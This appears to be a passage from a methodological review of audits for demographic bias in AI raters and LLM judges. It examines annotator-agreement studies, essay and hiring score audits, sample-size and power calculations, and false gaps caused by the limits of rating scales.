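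Their first regression included race, gender and the dataset, and had a pseudo-R² of 0.015. Pseudo-R² measures how much better a model predicts yes-or-no outcomes than a constant guess does. Their second regression added the rating itself as a control, along with four confounders: the difficulty of the text, the rater's sensitivity compared with other raters of the same text, the rater's agreement with others of the same race, and the rater's agreement with others of the same gender. Pseudo-R² rose to 0.213.

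The regression behind the 0.015 allows each dataset its own level of agreement. Differences between datasets account for nearly all of the variation it explains, and race and gender account for about 3% (own calculation from the coefficients). The increase to 0.213 in the second regression doesn't measure the effect of the confounders alone, because the rating itself has the largest coefficient in that regression.

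The measure of agreement within a group, which is the distance between a person's rating and their group's average, also has a flaw. When a comment has only one Black rater, that distance is zero, so the regression treats the rater as a member of a group in perfect agreement. This may be why the coefficient for Black raters grew in magnitude from −0.071 to −0.118 when Alipour and colleagues added the confounders, although one would expect confounders to shrink it.

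Neither regression has a term for individual raters. Most of the uncertainty about the coefficient for Black raters, −0.071, comes from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, where perhaps 11 Black people supplied nearly a third of all Black raters' labels. With a within-rater correlation of 0.05, the standard error would be about 0.04 and the coefficient would no longer be significant (own calculation). The coefficient for Asian raters was larger in magnitude, at −0.175, even though the Black–White gap was the only consistent one in the correlations. Roughly 19 people in the same corpus supplied about half of the Asian raters' labels.

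Because of these problems, the paper's analysis leaves the size of the Black–White gap uncertain. The problems don't undermine its main advice to test several datasets before making general claims and to include confounders in the analysis.

### Twenty-three models and one set of raters

Occhipinti and colleagues compared 23 models with 971 people who had rated offensiveness, politeness or the intimacy of tweets. Eleven were base models, trained only to continue text, and twelve were instruction-tuned, trained further to follow requests. The researchers used the earth mover's distance to score how similar each model's predicted ratings were to each group's ratings.

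On average, similarity was higher for White raters than for Black raters, by 0.089 for the base models and 0.047 for the instruction-tuned models. These gaps equal 0.36 and 0.19 points on the five-point scale. The instruction-tuned models' gap is close to those that Schäfer and colleagues found for GPT-4o and Claude.

Occhipinti and colleagues knew that groups with fewer ratings would look worse, so they repeated the comparison with one randomly chosen rating per group for each text and averaged 20 draws. The base models' gaps shrank substantially, and a few changed direction. The instruction-tuned models' gaps also shrank, but all twelve still favoured White raters. The paper therefore treats the order of the groups, but not the size of the gaps, as a finding about the instruction-tuned models.

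Another of their controls counts a success when a model's most probable rating is also the group's most common rating, or is tied for it. This prevents a model from gaining by spreading its probabilities widely, but it still favours groups with more ratings. Suppose each rater has a 50% chance of choosing the model's most probable rating and a 12.5% chance of choosing each of the other four. The model then succeeds 50% of the time when the group has one rating and 84% of the time when it has six (own calculation). Most of the race gaps for instruction-tuned models were larger with this control, as one would expect from the number of ratings alone.

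The gaps also differed by task. All twelve instruction-tuned models were closer to White raters than to Black raters on politeness and intimacy, but only nine were on offensiveness, where the average gap was 0.023. The spread in Schäfer and colleagues' results suggests that about 32 Black raters are enough to detect a gap of roughly 0.04 on this scale (own calculation), so the smaller offensiveness gap remains uncertain. On politeness, half of the instruction-tuned models were closest to Asian raters, which is further reason to doubt that models generally match White raters better than Asian raters.

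The reported confidence intervals don't resolve this uncertainty. Occhipinti and colleagues calculated an average for each combination of model, setting, task and group, then resampled those averages. The intervals show how the findings might change with a different mix of combinations, but not with different raters.

Using 23 models doesn't solve the problem either, because every model was compared with the same people. If the Black raters in the sample happened to hold unusual views, all the models' judgments would tend to differ from theirs. Suppose there is no gap in the population, but the sampling errors in different models' gaps have a correlation of 0.9. The gaps for all twelve instruction-tuned models would then favour the same group in about 60% of audits, compared with about one in 2,000 if the errors were independent (own calculation). Sun and colleagues' study of nine models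 has the same limitation.

The paper has firmer evidence about prompts that tell a model to answer as a member of a group. For instruction-tuned models, a prompt that named a Black rater reduced similarity to Black raters' judgments by 0.033 (interval −0.048 to −0.020). This time Occhipinti and colleagues resampled raters as well as models. On offensiveness, the prompt for Black women reduced similarity by 0.087 (interval −0.132 to −0.051). These effects are easier to detect than the gaps between groups because they compared each model with the same people twice, with and without the prompt.

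### Images judged by 637 people

Rastogi and colleagues designed their dataset, DIVE, to avoid tiny minority groups. They divided people into 30 groups by gender, three age bands and five ethnicities, and recruited 23 to 25 people for each. After quality checks, 637 people remained. Each person judged about 50 of 1,000 AI-generated images, and each image received about 32 ratings.

This design suits group comparisons much better than a representative sample does. Using the standard deviations from the earlier example of 11 raters per group, an auditor could detect an agreement gap of about 0.04 between two ethnic groups of 127 people, or 0.10 between two of the 30 smaller groups (own calculation).

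Rastogi and colleagues make little use of this in their own test of an AI evaluator. They asked one small model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, to rate the images, and calculated its rank correlation with each of the 30 groups. With no demographic information in the prompt, the average correlation was 0.009 for Black raters, 0.029 for White raters and 0.033 for East Asian raters.

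These numbers are all so close to zero that the model was hardly reproducing anyone's judgments. The paper gives no intervals for the differences. With 1,000 images, the difference between two ethnic groups' averages has a standard error of at least 0.012, before allowing for the choice of raters, so the smallest detectable gap is at least 0.034 (own calculation). The observed gap between Black and White raters was 0.020.

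When the prompt named the group that the model should represent, the average correlation rose to 0.23, with a similar increase for every group. This uniform increase suggests that the new prompt made the model better at rating images in general. The researchers could have tested whether the model adopted a particular group's views by also comparing each prompted version with the other groups.

Rastogi and colleagues also tested two safety classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, against the combined ratings of the whole pool. Both missed many images that people considered harmful because of bias or stereotypes, and LlavaGuard missed fewer of the sexually explicit or violent ones. An auditor could repeat this comparison for each ethnic group, with enough raters to detect moderate gaps.

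### Which findings replicate

The Black–White gap has the best support. It appears in individual ratings of offensiveness and politeness from two separate panels, after allowing for differences between raters. Occhipinti and colleagues add a third panel, which judged the intimacy of tweets, and also control for the number of ratings. But all three panels come from the United States, and two come from the same project. The gap is also modest, at around 0.2 points or less on a five-point scale.

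The differences between the human groups are better established than the models' tendency to match one group more closely. Pei and Jurgens found that Black raters scored the same comments about 0.29 points more offensive than White raters did. DIVE, which had different people rate images instead of text, also found that a Black rater was more likely than a White rater to give the higher harm score, with a probability of 0.57.

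Part of the agreement gap may come from how people use the scale. In Occhipinti and colleagues' data, Black raters gave higher scores than average for politeness and intimacy as well as offensiveness. The models underrated politeness relative to every group, so groups that gave higher scores were farther from the models. This could produce a gap of up to 0.12 points on politeness (own calculation). If GPT-4o and Claude underrate politeness in the same way, this could account for most of the 0.14 to 0.15 points that Schäfer and colleagues found. The models' scores would still fit Black raters' judgments less well, but correcting the general underrating might remove much of the gap.

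Age may matter as much as race in judgments of offensiveness. Schäfer and colleagues found that the gap between both models' offensiveness ratings and a rater's grew by 0.01 points per year of the rater's age, or about 0.4 points between the ages of 25 and 65. About 43 of the raters were 60 or older, more than were Black (own estimate). But they did not find this effect for politeness, and in Occhipinti and colleagues' audit the age group closest to the models varied by task.

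The findings about education are much weaker. Schäfer and colleagues report that models' politeness ratings were 0.34 to 0.57 points farther from those of people without a high-school diploma than from those of better-educated people. But this group supplied only 76 of the 11,151 ratings in their sample, or about three or four people's ratings (own estimate). Occhipinti and colleagues excluded the group because it was too small. All twelve of their instruction-tuned models were closest to college-educated raters on politeness, but nine were closest to raters with a high-school education on offensiveness.

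Santy and colleagues report that models and datasets agree least with non-binary people and non-native English speakers. Schäfer and colleagues estimate that the models are slightly closer to non-binary raters than to men. But they had only about seven non-binary raters for comments and 15 for emails, so they could have missed gaps of 0.38 and 0.26 points respectively (own calculation). Their result therefore doesn't contradict Santy and colleagues' finding.

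The same difficulty applies to claims about combinations of traits. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) assembled the data that Occhipinti and colleagues later used. In *Beyond Demographics*, they found that many combinations of age, gender, race and education were represented by only one rater. Among the people who judged comments, the largest group sharing a combination was 17 White women in their fifties with a college degree.

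Orlikowski and colleagues also trained a language model to predict individual ratings from these traits. The traits improved its predictions mainly for people whose combination of traits was unique and so identified them. They gave almost no improvement for people who were not in the training data. This is evidence against using demographic profiles to imitate individuals, but it is compatible with a modest agreement gap between groups. The offensiveness test used 53 such raters, of whom about seven would have been Black (own estimate).

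## Published audits of models that score people and their work

The precision of an audit that compares how accurately a model scores different groups depends on how many essays, applicants or students it has from each group. Two audits from 2026 each collected tens of thousands of scores, but one had no record of the writers' groups, and the other used only 12 different applications in each of its three domains. Both therefore provide less information about group differences than the number of scores suggests.

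### The 0.10 threshold for essay scores

Testing companies compared human and machine essay scores by group long before LLMs existed. In *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012) subtract the average human score from the average machine score and divide by the standard deviation of the human scores. They flag a difference of more than 0.15 across all test takers or more than 0.10 within any group.

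Detecting a difference of 0.10 takes a lot of essays. If human and machine scores have equal variances and a correlation of $\rho$, the number needed from one group for 80% power is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 2(1-\rho)}{0.10^2}.$$

At a correlation of 0.8, that is 314 essays. To show that the difference in one group is 0.10 larger than in another, the auditor needs twice as many from each (own calculations):

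| Correlation between human and machine | Essays to test one group | Essays per group to compare two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 157 | 314 |
| 0.8 | 314 | 628 |
| 0.5 | 785 | 1,570 |

An auditor who skips the significance test and flags any group whose difference exceeds 0.10 will raise many false alarms. With 50 essays from a group and a correlation of 0.8, chance alone pushes the difference past 0.10 in 26% of audits. With ten such groups, the auditor would flag at least one 95% of the time even if the scorer were fair. The auditor would also miss a true difference of 0.15 in a group of 50 about 29% of the time (own calculations).

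### Twelve LLM judges and 2,377 essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 12 LLM judges on 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and on 1,400 English school essays. Each judge scored every essay at least three times, except that one became unavailable before the English part. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data.

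The judges' average scores on the 1,000-point ENEM scale ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 points below it. Their correlations with the human scores were still all between 0.47 and 0.56, because marking every essay down by the same amount does not change the correlation. But a judge that marks 189 points low is about one standard deviation below the human average, so it would fail the 0.10 threshold in nearly every group even if it favoured none of them. The auditor therefore has to compare groups with one another.

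The study couldn't compare demographic groups, because neither collection of essays records the writers' demographics. The 977 Brazilian essays would also have been too few to detect a gap of 0.10 standard deviations. After Sunkavalli corrected for each judge's average harshness, the judges' scores still typically missed the human scores by 160 points, or about 0.9 standard deviations. With errors that large, detecting a 0.10 gap would take about 1,240 essays from each group. With 977 essays, the minimum detectable gap would be 0.16 standard deviations, or 29 points, if two groups had written equal numbers, and 48 points if one group had written a tenth of them (own calculations).

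In an exploratory analysis, Sunkavalli tested whether judges treated different kinds of essays differently. Five of 11 judges changed noticeably in harshness between the Portuguese and English collections. But the collections also differ in genre, scoring rules and human graders, so this is not evidence about the effect of the writers' first language.

Differences by essay quality are more relevant to fairness. On the ENEM essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Some of this is regression to the mean, since the essays with the lowest human scores include some that the human marked too low. Sunkavalli therefore sorted the English essays by one trained rater's scores and compared the judges' scores with a second rater's. The judges still compressed scores towards the middle on two of the four essay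 sets, but not on the third, and they spread scores out on the fourth.

Compressing scores into a narrower range can produce a group gap even if the judge's scores don't depend on who wrote the essay. Suppose a judge's score rises by only 0.8 points for each point of quality, and one group's essays are half a standard deviation better on average. The judge will then underrate that group by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the other (own calculation). The disadvantage is real, but the remedy is to rescale the scores rather than look for prejudice in the model.

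Sunkavalli reports two of the planned tests as null results. The first tested whether correcting for harshness would change which judges agreed best with humans. The correction swapped 16 pairs of judges in the ranking, but the largest swap involved a difference of 0.029 in weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more. Chance could produce differences of up to 0.107, so the test could not have detected real changes smaller than that.

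The second prediction was that a model update could change harshness without changing agreement with humans. Harshness changed in all five comparisons between versions, but agreement also clearly changed in four of them, so this is better described as a failed prediction than a null result. The update from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered ENEM scores by 133 points. If the old version scored one district's essays and the new version scored another's, the update alone would create a gap of 0.74 standard deviations.

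Such shifts are much easier to detect than group gaps. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions gave at least 86% power to detect four of the five shifts. The smallest shift, 19 points, required about 100 essays. A group gap of 0.10 standard deviations is nearly the same size, 18 points, but would require about 2,500 essays in total. This is because two versions of a model tend to give the same essay similar scores, whereas a group comparison uses different essays and includes all the disagreement between the judge and the human graders.

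Scoring each essay more often would not help much. Repeated scores from the same judge were already consistent. Averaging three of them brought the best judge closer to a trained rater than a second trained rater was, but on only one of the four English sets.

### How small groups mislead audits of student predictions

Many universities use models that predict which students will drop out. In *Beyond “Biased or Not”*, Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026) argue that audits of these models often mistake sampling error for bias. They point to one study in which 18 of the 72 students were Hispanic or Latinx, and another with four Native American students and 831 White students.

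One set of simulations used a model that misclassified 10% of students in every group. With ten students in the smaller group, the difference in false-positive rates ranged from −0.115 to 0.188 in the middle 90% of simulations. Only about seven of those ten students could be false positives, so the two ends of the range correspond to zero and two errors among them (own calculation).

The results were even less stable for AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random student who had the outcome being predicted above one who did not. When only a tenth of students had the outcome and the model was weak, the difference in AUC ranged from −0.561 to 0.404. In a group of ten, only one student had the outcome, so the group's AUC depended entirely on where the model ranked that student.

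Choi and colleagues recommend using large enough groups but give no minimum size. In their false-positive example, keeping the middle 90% of results within 0.05 of zero would take about 140 students in the smaller group if the other group is very large (own calculation). When no more data are available, they suggest a bootstrap interval, though resampling ten students adds no information about other students.

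In their own example, they trained a model on 70% of 3,630 students' records and tested it on the rest. Its false-positive rate was 0.063 higher for women than for men, with an interval from −0.028 to 0.153. Only students who dropped out count towards this rate, so the 3,630 records left only about 210 students of each gender to test on. With that many, the minimum detectable gap is 0.13 (own calculation).

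The interval for the AUC gap, −0.004 to 0.069, may be too narrow. Choi and colleagues drew bootstrap samples of 3,630 students, while the test data had about 1,090. If they measured the gap on the test data alone, the interval should run from about −0.03 to 0.10 (own calculation).

### Identical applications with different names

An auditor can test for bias without human scores by giving the model the same work with different information about its author. The University of Zurich news report *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* describes an experiment in which LLMs judged identical texts less favourably when told that the author was Chinese. Because the text stays the same, the difference must come from the label or from randomness in the model.

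Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used this design for hiring, lending and medical triage. They invented 12 applications in each domain and paired each with 40 names, five for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. Five LLMs rated the applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applications in sets of four. These tests and some additional experiments took 40,726 requests.

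They wanted to know whether a result from an earlier study of charitable aid would also appear in these domains. In that study, LLMs favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking them side by side. In the main test, they looked for this reversal in hiring and did not find it. The estimate was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17, wide enough to include a reversal of the original size.

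None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The rating gap in hiring was 0.047 points in favour of Black applicants (interval 0.002 to 0.092), about half the 0.090 points found in the charity study. With a standard error of 0.023, the minimum detectable gap was 0.064 points before correction. If the true gap were 0.047 points, it would have a 12% chance of passing the corrected threshold by itself (own calculation), so the non-significant result is weak evidence that there is no gap.

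The lending result was stronger. Black applicants' ratings were 0.045 points higher, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.074, which implies a P value of about 0.002. The result would have remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 12 rating comparisons, though not for all 36 (own calculation). In triage the gap was 0.003 points, and the upper end of the interval was 0.021. These models seem to slightly favour Black applicants when rating them for jobs and loans, although the evidence for hiring alone is weak.

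Vohra and Ravikiran also ran an equivalence test on the hiring ratings, using the published gap of 0.090 as the margin. The data ruled out gaps above 0.084, so the evaluators passed. The hiring gap is therefore smaller than the published one, but it could be nearly as large. A margin copied from an earlier result also doesn't indicate how much bias is acceptable.

Even this narrow pass depends on the choice of 12 applications. The main regression allows some applications to be better than others, but it assumes names have the same effect on every application. That effect could easily vary when models give whole-number scores, since a small preference changes the score only if the application is near the boundary between two numbers. If the gap varied between applications with a standard deviation of 0.10 points, and the reported standard error left this out, the bound would rise from 0.084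 to about 0.108 and the test would fail (own calculation). Vohra and Ravikiran repeated the analysis without each application in turn, and no estimate moved by more than 0.02 standard deviations. No single application therefore explains the whole hiring gap, but one could explain about half of it.

Detecting a gap of 0.047 with 80% power after the correction would take about four times as much data (own calculation). The extra data should come from new applications and names, because rerunning the models on the same ones would mostly measure the same 12 cases more precisely.

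The gap may also have little effect on who gets an interview. When the models made yes-or-no decisions, they shortlisted Black applicants 0.2 percentage points less often than White applicants, with an interval from 0.5 points less often to 0.2 points more often. Arcuschin and colleagues found hiring effects of 3 to 5 points with other models and applications, so results from one set of materials may not carry over to another.

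For rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran added 600 sets of applications after seeing that their first estimate was imprecise. With the combined data, they ruled out a penalty against Black applicants of more than 0.052 positions in hiring, which was below the margin of 0.067. In lending and triage, they could not rule out a penalty as large as the margin.

The auditors conclude that the design of an audit affects its verdict more than demographic bias does. Being listed first was worth 0.11 positions, about twice the largest demographic effect in standard deviations, but the interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero. A mistake they found in their own work is better evidence. When they reworded the rating instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 standard deviations lower than White ones, with an interval from −0.42 to −0.22. However, the schedule had put Black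 names on weaker applications. On the same applications, the effect of the new wording was −0.01. Collecting more ratings under the faulty schedule would have narrowed the interval around −0.32.

All of these results are gaps in scores between groups. The study has no human scores, so it cannot show whether the models agree with human recruiters or loan officers equally well for each group. Even if names had no effect on a model's scores, it could still score real applicants from one group inaccurately, for instance because it undervalues the schools they attended or the way they write.

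### False gaps from the ends of a scale

To compare scoring errors between groups, an auditor subtracts the human average from the model's average in each group, and then subtracts one group's result from the other's. Economists call this difference in differences. It removes harshness that applies equally to everyone, but it can fail when scores reach the top or bottom of the scale.

Suppose humans and an LLM judge score essays from 1 to 5, and the judge is exactly one point harsher on everyone. That is a quarter of the scale, about the average harshness on one of Sunkavalli's English essay sets. One group's essays would average 3 and the other's 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. But nobody can receive less than 1, so the recorded averages are different (own calculations, with normally distributed scores before the limits apply):

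| | Stronger group | Weaker group |
|---|---|---|
| Human average, no limits | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Judge's average, no limits | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Human average, as recorded | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| Judge's average, as recorded | 2.08 | 1.40 |
| Recorded difference | −0.92 | −0.68 |

The judge appears to be 0.23 points more lenient towards the weaker group, although it treats both groups identically. Essays that already have the lowest possible score cannot be marked any lower, which hides much of the judge's severity towards that group.

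A larger sample makes this error look more certain. If human and judge scores correlate at 0.8, an auditor would declare the false gap significant a little under half the time with 50 essays per group, and almost every time with 500 (own calculations).

The same problem occurs at the top of the scale when a judge gives mostly high scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* found that LLM judges' ratings bunch near the top, with frequent ties. This bunching can also hide a real gap, because a judge that gives nearly everyone a 5 has little room to score one group above another.

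*CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots encourage users to treat them as companions, shows how much the choice of judge can matter. It compared each chatbot's scores in test conversations with its scores in control conversations. One of its two LLM judges rarely gave the lowest score, so the controls averaged 1.21 with that judge and 0.29 with the other. This shrank or reversed the measured effects for Anthropic's Claude models, whose controls had scored lowest with the other judge. The ranking of the chatbots hardly changed. The same arithmetic would apply if the groups were students instead of chatbots.

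The range of the scale may also affect comparisons between groups of raters. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that LLM judges agreed more with women on a scale from 0 to 10, but more with men on a different scale. Without standard errors for these differences, it is unclear whether the reversal is due to chance.

An auditor can check whether a gap persists among work that scored well away from the limits of the scale. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) did this after finding that LLM judges lowered their scores when they saw an earlier score. The drop was larger near the top of the scale, as expected from a ceiling effect, but it was still 0.23 points elsewhere, so the ceiling could not fully explain it. In an essay audit, the auditor should select mid-range essays using a second human score that she leaves out of the comparison. Otherwise, regression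 to the mean can create another false gap.

An auditor can also use a Tobit model, which treats the lowest possible score as "this low or lower" and the highest as "this high or higher", and estimates what the averages would have been without those limits. *The As-If Machine* (2026) used one to check whether a ceiling had hidden changes in people's attitudes, and found no evidence that it had. In the essay example, a Tobit model would recover the judge's equal harshness, but only because the scores follow the normal curve the model assumes.

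*Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes* (2020), which studies attitudes to gun control, instead compares the share of people at or above each point on the scale, because a single cut-off shows only part of the difference. In the essay example, the judge lowers the share of essays scoring above 2 by 34 percentage points in both groups, but the share scoring above 3 falls by 34 points in the stronger group and 14 in the weaker one (own calculations). If 3 is the pass mark, the judge's harshness, though equal for both groups, causes many more students in the stronger group to fail.

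Lee and Lee (2025), in *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios*, consider ordinary difference in differences problematic for outcomes with limits and recommend models suited to the type of outcome, such as logit models for categories. However, those models measure a different quantity. In log odds, the share above 3 falls by 1.7 in the stronger group and 2.1 in the weaker one, so the judge now appears harsher on the weaker group (own calculation). Auditors should therefore choose the scale before they see the results, based on how schools or employers will use the scores.
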